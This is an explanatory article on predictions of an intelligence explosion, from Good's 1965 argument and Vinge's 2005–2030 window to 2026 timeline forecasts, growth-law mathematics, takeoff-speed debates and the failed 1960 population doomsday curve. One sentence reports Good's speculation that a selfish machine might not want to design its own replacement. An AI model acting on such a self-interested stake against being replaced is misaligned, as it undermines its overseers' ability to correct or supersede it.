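# Predictions of an intelligence explosion and the timing of transformative AI

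## What is being predicted, and how a forecast is built

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help build their successors, so that advances that would have taken years take months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and later writers attached dates to it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and what he called the singularity in 2045. For decades it was mostly futurists who discussed the subject, but by 2026 companies that build AI and researchers who advise governments were discussing it too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence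 explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper urges policymakers to prepare for an explosion in advance, although it calls the evidence for one preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### Arrival, takeoff and impact

Predictions in this field often conflate three separate claims. The first is about arrival, the date when AI reaches some stated level of ability. A forecast of that date is called a timeline. The second is about takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The third is about impact, or how fast the economy, science and daily life change as a result. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

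Good inferred takeoff directly from arrival. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Progress may also be limited by a bottleneck, an input or step that nobody can speed up, such as the computing power that experiments need. In either case, research could slow down even if it were fully automated.

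The inference from takeoff to impact is no more certain. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems may do little to speed up technology, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulation applies. They also expect the delays to be uneven. AI could speed the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject each recipient. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems may improve quickly at the narrow skills useful for AI research but much more slowly at the broad range of tasks the economy pays for. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that in ordinary firms, managers must also redesign work and employees must decide when to trust the systems.

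### Terms, and how a definition moves a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as a level at which systems outperform people on most tasks, which is harder than matching them. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Unlike AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, transformative AI is defined by its effects once people use it, so any predicted date for it includes a guess about impact.

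Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates. Definitions vary, so a laboratory can have recursive self-improvement under one definition but not another. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Axios uses a slightly less strict definition, AI that repeatedly helps build its successors with minimal human guidance, and reports that the industry has not reached that point.

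"Singularity" has two senses. In mathematics, it is a time at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. In futurism, it is a point beyond which change is too fast to foresee or control. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", he cannot have meant the mathematical sense.

Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean the compression of years of advance into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the case in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. If AI research ran ten times faster for two years and then stalled for lack of chips, Chan and colleagues could count that as an explosion, but it would not meet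 Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

The effect of the definition on dates is easiest to see where the same people forecast two thresholds at once, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count a Superhuman AI Researcher as having arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All of the forecasters thought the automated researcher would probably arrive during 2027, but their probabilities that the broader system would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. For the more cautious forecasters, changing the definition alone moves the event from "probably in 2027" to "probably later".

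### The four parts of a dated forecast

Behind every date stand four choices, though writers often leave one of them unstated:

- a quantity to extrapolate
- a growth law that carries the quantity forward
- a threshold that the quantity must cross
- an event that the forecaster expects to follow.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an earlier forecast from the same group, states all four. The quantity is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The growth law is a doubling every few months, and the threshold is a particular task length. The event is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

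For steady doubling the arithmetic is short:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

If the horizon starts at 8 working hours (an invented figure) and the threshold is three working years, or about 6,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 750-fold. That takes about 9.6 doublings, or about 53 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months. With a threshold of one working year, the wait falls to 44 months, and if the doubling time is also shortened to 4 months, it falls to 32 months.

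Daniel Kokotajlo made both of these changes in April 2026. He cut the required task length from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model is more elaborate than the formula above, and data from newly measured AI systems were also added to it. But part of the shift came from his changed opinion about the required task length, which no measurement could have settled.

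The threshold is often the weakest part of a forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the time horizon measurements. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks on real work than the benchmark trends imply. If he is right, AI could reach the threshold on benchmarks on schedule without the predicted event following.

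### Three growth laws

Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year, so it doubles at regular intervals. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after one year.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
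|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |

The doublings in the last column take 1 year, then ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and the endless series adds up to exactly 2 years. At the times listed, the values follow the formula 2 ÷ (2 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. The formula has a mathematical singularity at t = 2. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the growth law must have failed by that date, and the forecaster needs a separate argument about what will happen instead. An exponential curve gives a date only if the forecaster adds a threshold.

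The first two rows alone are not enough to tell the three laws apart. Real data series are longer but noisy, and the same difficulty arises in practice. Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement over whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and say that the answer can lead to vastly different predictions.

One equation covers all three cases by making the speed of growth proportional to the quantity raised to some power p. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the quantity keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same dividing line for AI research. They consider a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance) while outside inputs stay constant. If this raises the pace of improvement by more than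 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the pace by less, the percentage growth rate falls. A related measure, the returns to research effort, also has its dividing line at 1. The power may change over time, however, and a bottleneck could end an acceleration that was already under way.

A linear extrapolation can give an earlier date than an exponential one. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which research to pursue, along a straight line and got an automated researcher between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the speedups that AI companies' staff report for themselves exponentially gave mid-2028. The linear method gave the earlier date because it extrapolated a different quantity to a different threshold.

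### Medians, intervals and conditions

A median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI at 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2050. The median is 2030 and the 80% probability interval runs from 2027 to 2050. The interval extends much further after the median than before it, as it usually does in this field, because the event cannot happen in the past and may take a very long time. This forecast leaves a 50% chance that 2030 will pass without AGI. One missed median is therefore only mild evidence against a forecaster, though a long run of them is strong evidence.

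Small differences near 50% also look larger than they are. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project about 2027. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year below 50%, though not far below. Forecasters who give 45% and 55% would plan for nearly the same world, even if they appeared on opposite sides in a headline.

The confidence intervals on measurements can also understate the uncertainty. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment, as quoted by The Indian Express, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate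 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The confidence interval evidently omits some of the uncertainty from the choice of method.

Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for example, gave their November dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely the event is if one happens. If the chance of an event by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Because this is below 50%, the median moves past 2027, even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

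Forecasters also condition their models on new evidence. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. When METR's report appeared, the group used it to estimate that the factor was 1.7, kept only the simulated futures that matched, and got a median of February 2027 for the automated researcher. That median is based on a small share of the simulations, from a model that had just forecast poorly. The group presented it alongside several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave later dates.

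### AI in late 2026

The newest models in November 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. That month an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, according to Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the current acceleration at the company to AI. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have little way to check that conclusion. Human researchers still directed the work. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic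 co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

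## Good's argument of 1965 and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Good first made the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), three years before his better-known paper. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and reach the baby Newton and beyond for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. He guessed the date would be 1978.

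In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) a definition takes the place of the lizard. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
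4. Those machines will design better ones in turn, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Step 1 is a forecast, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from the definition. Step 4 is harder to justify, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first machine, then a machine that can improve on the best human design can improve on its own. The same reasoning applies to its successor, provided that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. Even then, the reasoning does not show how large each gain is or how long it takes, and a series of ever smaller gains could satisfy all four steps while intelligence levels off.

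In 1962 Good acknowledged that progress might level off once machines were "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry. In that case, the main hope of an explosion would be specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but gave little support for this. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

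By 1965 Good was more cautious, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true. There is little to learn from the failures, because Good did not derive his dates from a growth law. He used his 1962 figures (some ten billion neurons in the human cortex, against electronic parts a million times faster) to estimate cost. His guess about design was more accurate. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

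### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge supplied the trend that Good had left out. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, described four ways in which greater than human intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
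- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

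Vinge devoted much of the essay to combining humans and machines, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely an easier route than pure AI, since the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. He proposed projects ranging from teams of people and computers at chess tournaments to direct connections with the nervous system. He wrote that a link of 100 bits per second into the brain would already help stroke victims, and that the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He had hoped that this route would be safer, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers said that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition have shaped the human mind.

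Researchers at the time disagreed by a factor of ten million about how powerful the hardware would have to be. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own window. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and the larger in about 66 years, around 2058.

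Unusually for someone predicting the singularity, Vinge also described how to tell if his prediction was failing. Hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design. They did not level off on his schedule. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad puts the best circuits at 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which works out at 25 doublings in 50 years. Vinge still allowed for other outcomes, and his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* lists the singularity as the third of several scenarios, alongside one in which hardware and software reach a lasting equilibrium.

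In late 2026 the window still has about four years to run, but it will be hard to say whether the event falls inside it. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that combination counts as superhuman, the event came before the window opened, but if the event requires the runaway growth in intelligence that he expected to follow, it has not yet come.

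### The series that adds up to four years

Vinge expected each generation of intelligent machines to create the next on a still shorter time scale. Chalmers quotes the best-known arithmetic for this idea from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher on AI risk. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes researchers two years of work, and that the researchers are AI programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one, the next in six months, and so on:

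2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This is hyperbolic growth, and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. If the researchers moved to faster machines continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, this would happen after 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

All of this assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the total rises to eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If each takes more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

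A bottleneck also removes the infinity, though growth may still be very fast. Suppose about ten weeks of each project, a tenth of the original two years, goes to building factories and waiting for materials, which no amount of thinking can speed up. The doublings then take 2, 1.1, 0.65 years and so on, and never less than 0.2. Ten of them, enough for a thousandfold gain, take 5.6 years, compared with just under four in the original series. Critics who point to a bottleneck therefore have to show that it is large.

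The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), had already built a fuller model, with money in it. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A is 0.1733, so the cost of computing halves every four years if the community stays at its starting size. Spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper, which lets the same budget add researchers faster.

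For any positive budget, c becomes infinite at a finite time. With R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculates that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with R = 1. Solving the equations exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

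Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars, and by 2025 the price would fall to 100 million. With spending of ten million dollars a year, growth in his model would then become infinite about 11 years later, around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, but he expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those years. The forecast is weakest on software, because his model starts only when machines can do the research. He thought they would need a general theory of problem solving, and he allowed 1 to 50 years for it.

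### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers wanted a conclusion that did not depend on infinite speed or on a hardware trend. He distinguished three levels: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI will lead to AI+ soon after (within decades), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that (again within decades). Each premise holds only without what he calls defeaters, such as a war that halts research or a decision not to build the next system.

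Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. Many philosophers deny that a machine could be conscious or truly understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do much the same and point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, but a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

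The third premise is Good's step 4. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also gives the contrary case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. With those shrinking gains, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point.

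Chalmers suggests that small differences in design ability between people can produce enormous differences in results. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The thesis need not hold for ever or for every kind of system, as long as it holds for one kind over as many generations as superintelligence requires. He also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". Suppose that better programs write better programs. Programming ability will then explode, and any ability that depends on it will grow too. How much else depends on it is an open question, and Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

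Chalmers expected AI later than the optimists did. He thought software, not hardware, was holding it back. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He judged that once AI existed, the most likely obstacle to an explosion would be a lack of will or deliberate prevention. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

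### Chollet, Thorstad and the replies

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, disputed the link between intelligence and design ability in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a whole situation, including a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone gains little. He also argued that no individual human has designed a mind greater than a human one, because civilisation does the designing, over generations and with accumulated tools. Science already improves its own instruments and methods, yet Chollet saw only linear progress despite a rapidly growing workforce. Yudkowsky replied the same year that people outperform chimpanzees across a huge range of environments, which suggests that a better brain matters a great deal.

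Thorstad grants more than Chollet does. For the sake of argument, he accepts both general intelligence and human-level machines, and disputes only the predicted growth. He observes that Chalmers' comparison with Turing draws on a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. These points are correct, and they leave almost no direct evidence for the proportionality thesis.

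Thorstad challenges the thesis by pointing to bottlenecks, physical limits, and the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, which economists have measured in chip-making and other fields. He argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. However, the arithmetic above shows that a slower process may still be extremely fast.

Thorstad also discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. If effort rises in line with intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom instead assumes that progress becomes easier as intelligence rises, which makes growth hyperbolic, with a thousandfold gain in 17.9 months and infinite intelligence at 18. He based this assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and supposed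 that roughly constant effort had sustained it. Thorstad answers that the effort had grown enormously. Without the assumption that progress becomes easier, the model gives no reason to expect intelligence to become infinite.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The strength of this objection depends on the units. Each fixed gain in chess rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, had already conceded that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly has the same weakness.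 Until someone shows which scale tracks the ability to design better AI, these performance curves are weak evidence for either side.

Thorstad's case is strongest as a claim about the burden of proof. Growth by several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary prediction, and its defenders have offered little evidence for it. He seems to have moved towards this position, since he called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his working paper but "undersupported" in the published version (Thorstad, 2024). He also allows that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. One reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, uses this concession. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Chalmers had a similar fallback, that a limited gain in intelligence combined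 with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

### One sudden takeoff or many gradual ones

People who accept that AI will accelerate its own progress may still disagree about whether this will happen within one project or across many. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in blog posts in 2008, later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means a sudden local takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could find a few deep insights, build a system able to rewrite its own code, and pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, copying and trading with one another as firms do.

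Hanson reasoned from how large systems usually improve. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that progress consists mostly of many small gains, and that builders and users make more of them than research laboratories do. A system with more interacting parts should therefore improve more smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. He did not rule out very fast growth, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. Yudkowsky thought the analogy failed because no firm in history had been able to redesign the intelligence of its own staff.

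The dispute is about how useful one project's improvements are to others, and how quickly they leak out. A small lead can grow into a decisive one if useful advances are few, large and easy to keep secret. If they are numerous and small, no project can make them all, and a leader that refuses to trade will fall behind. Yudkowsky later restated his position in terms of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains to improve itself, and called the subject an open problem. Several companies have so far advanced at roughly the same pace, which favours Hanson, but this is weak evidence because Yudkowsky's prediction is about the stage at which AI does the research without human help.

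Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the disagreement measurable in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows at about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before anyone built the most powerful ones. He also thought a slow takeoff would mean that large changes begin earlier, since the economy has to pass through the intermediate stage.

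Even a smooth hyperbola counts as slow by this test. On such a curve, output doubles each time the number of years left until it becomes infinite halves. The four-year doubling therefore runs from eight years before that point to four years before it, and the one-year doubling starts only two years before it. The definition excludes a jump from ordinary growth straight to annual doubling, as might happen if one project pulled far ahead as Yudkowsky described. But the definition measures impact, so if a laboratory kept a vastly superhuman system to itself, Christiano's measure might show no change until the system was used in the economy.

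## Fitting curves to population and world output: the doomsday of November 2026

Good and Vinge argued from what machines might one day do, while other forecasters looked for acceleration in thousands of years of historical data and fitted curves to it. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most exact of these predictions in *Science* in November 1960. By their formula, the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

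### A hyperbola through two thousand years

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that humans differ because they communicate. People who pool what they know act less like rivals and more like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They wrote this as

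growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

where N is the population, and a and k are constants. If k is close to 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, and growth is hyperbolic.

They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and looked for the constants that fitted best. The result, with t as the calendar year, was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of this curve. Its denominator reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on 13 November. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day had no significance. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, interprets the choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described the equations as earnest in 1960.

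On this curve, the yearly growth rate is always 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives two ways to check the forecast. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles the real figures for 1960 and 1980 below, with the average growth rate over the decade after each.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth by the formula | Real growth |
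|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 | 14.4% | about 1% |

For decades the formula underestimated the world's population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was still above the formula's prediction as late as 1994. But by 1980 the growth rate had already fallen below the predicted rate. Because a population's size reflects all its past growth, the total still seemed to fit the formula for well over a decade after the growth rate had stopped fitting. Anyone testing a forecast of accelerating growth should therefore check the growth rate first.

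Even with the date moved 5.5 years later, to the end of its margin of error, the curve gives about 15 billion people for 2020, far more than the actual population. No human population could have followed the curve to the end. Even if nobody died, growth of 14% a year would require every woman of childbearing age to have a baby about every 21 months.

### Why population growth slowed

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the paper appeared, and has since fallen by half. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his analysis. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition.

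For most of history, better technology fed more people, who lived about as poorly as their ancestors. In the industrial era, output grew faster than population, so incomes rose, and richer people had fewer children. One explanation, which Roodman adopts, is that modern technology makes schooling more valuable, so parents spend more on educating each child and have fewer children.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that food production would keep up with population. They expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. But they thought only a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", could bring families down to a little above two children, and that it would be extraordinarily difficult to build. Average family size has since fallen most of the way to that level without any worldwide mechanism.

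Their forecast would hold only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, which it did not. The curve fit the data closely, but nearly all the data came from a world of poor people, in which extra output led to more children, so the fit could not show how people would behave once they were rich. Some later work avoids the problem by stopping early. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), for example, covers the years from 1 CE to 1973. A good fit over that period describes the acceleration well but is little evidence about whether it continues.

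### Kremer's explanation of the curve

Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. His simplest model has three steps:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore make technology improve twice as fast.
2. Land is fixed, so for any level of technology the population rises until income per person falls to subsistence. Better technology leads to more people, who are no richer.
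3. Population growth is therefore proportional to the growth of technology, which is proportional to population.

The growth rate of population is g × p ÷ (1 − α), where p is population, g is research productivity per person and 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. If landowners receive a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found growth roughly proportional to population over most of that time. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This second test is valuable because it does not depend on the shape of a single curve. It has to use isolated societies because connected countries borrow ideas. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which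 is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

A fuller version of the model can also explain the slowdown. If population takes time to respond to better technology, incomes gradually rise above subsistence, and at high incomes the birth rate falls. In this version, the acceleration helped cause the slowdown. But Kremer published 25 years after growth peaked, so the model did not predict it.

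### Hanson's modes and Roodman's random histories

Once extra output no longer led to extra people, the size of the economy seemed a better guide to humanity's capacity to innovate. Economic growth had also slowed less than population growth. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to 74 trillion dollars at 1990 prices.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of output as three modes of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) rather than a single hyperbola. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last. He drew the "weak" suggestion that a new mode might appear within a century and double output in days. If output now doubles in 19 years, a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to about ten weeks.

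The growth modes lead to a different forecast from the hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that growth could be slower than on a continuously accelerating curve until the next mode arrives, and then much faster. However, Hanson's pattern rests on only two transitions. Roodman also objects that Hanson's equation, taken literally, implies that the beginnings of industry were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago.

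Roodman returned to the single curve but added chance. In his model, which he fitted to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the growth rate is roughly

s × y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world output, δ is a constant, and s sets the overall pace. Any B above zero produces hyperbolic growth. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that (leaving δ aside) an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. The shocks stand for events such as plagues, and they make an enormous difference to timing. Among twenty simulated histories that started in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

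When Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The modelled chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This near-certainty is an artefact of the calculation, which allows for random events and imprecise estimates of the constants but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, as happened with the failed forecast of 1960.

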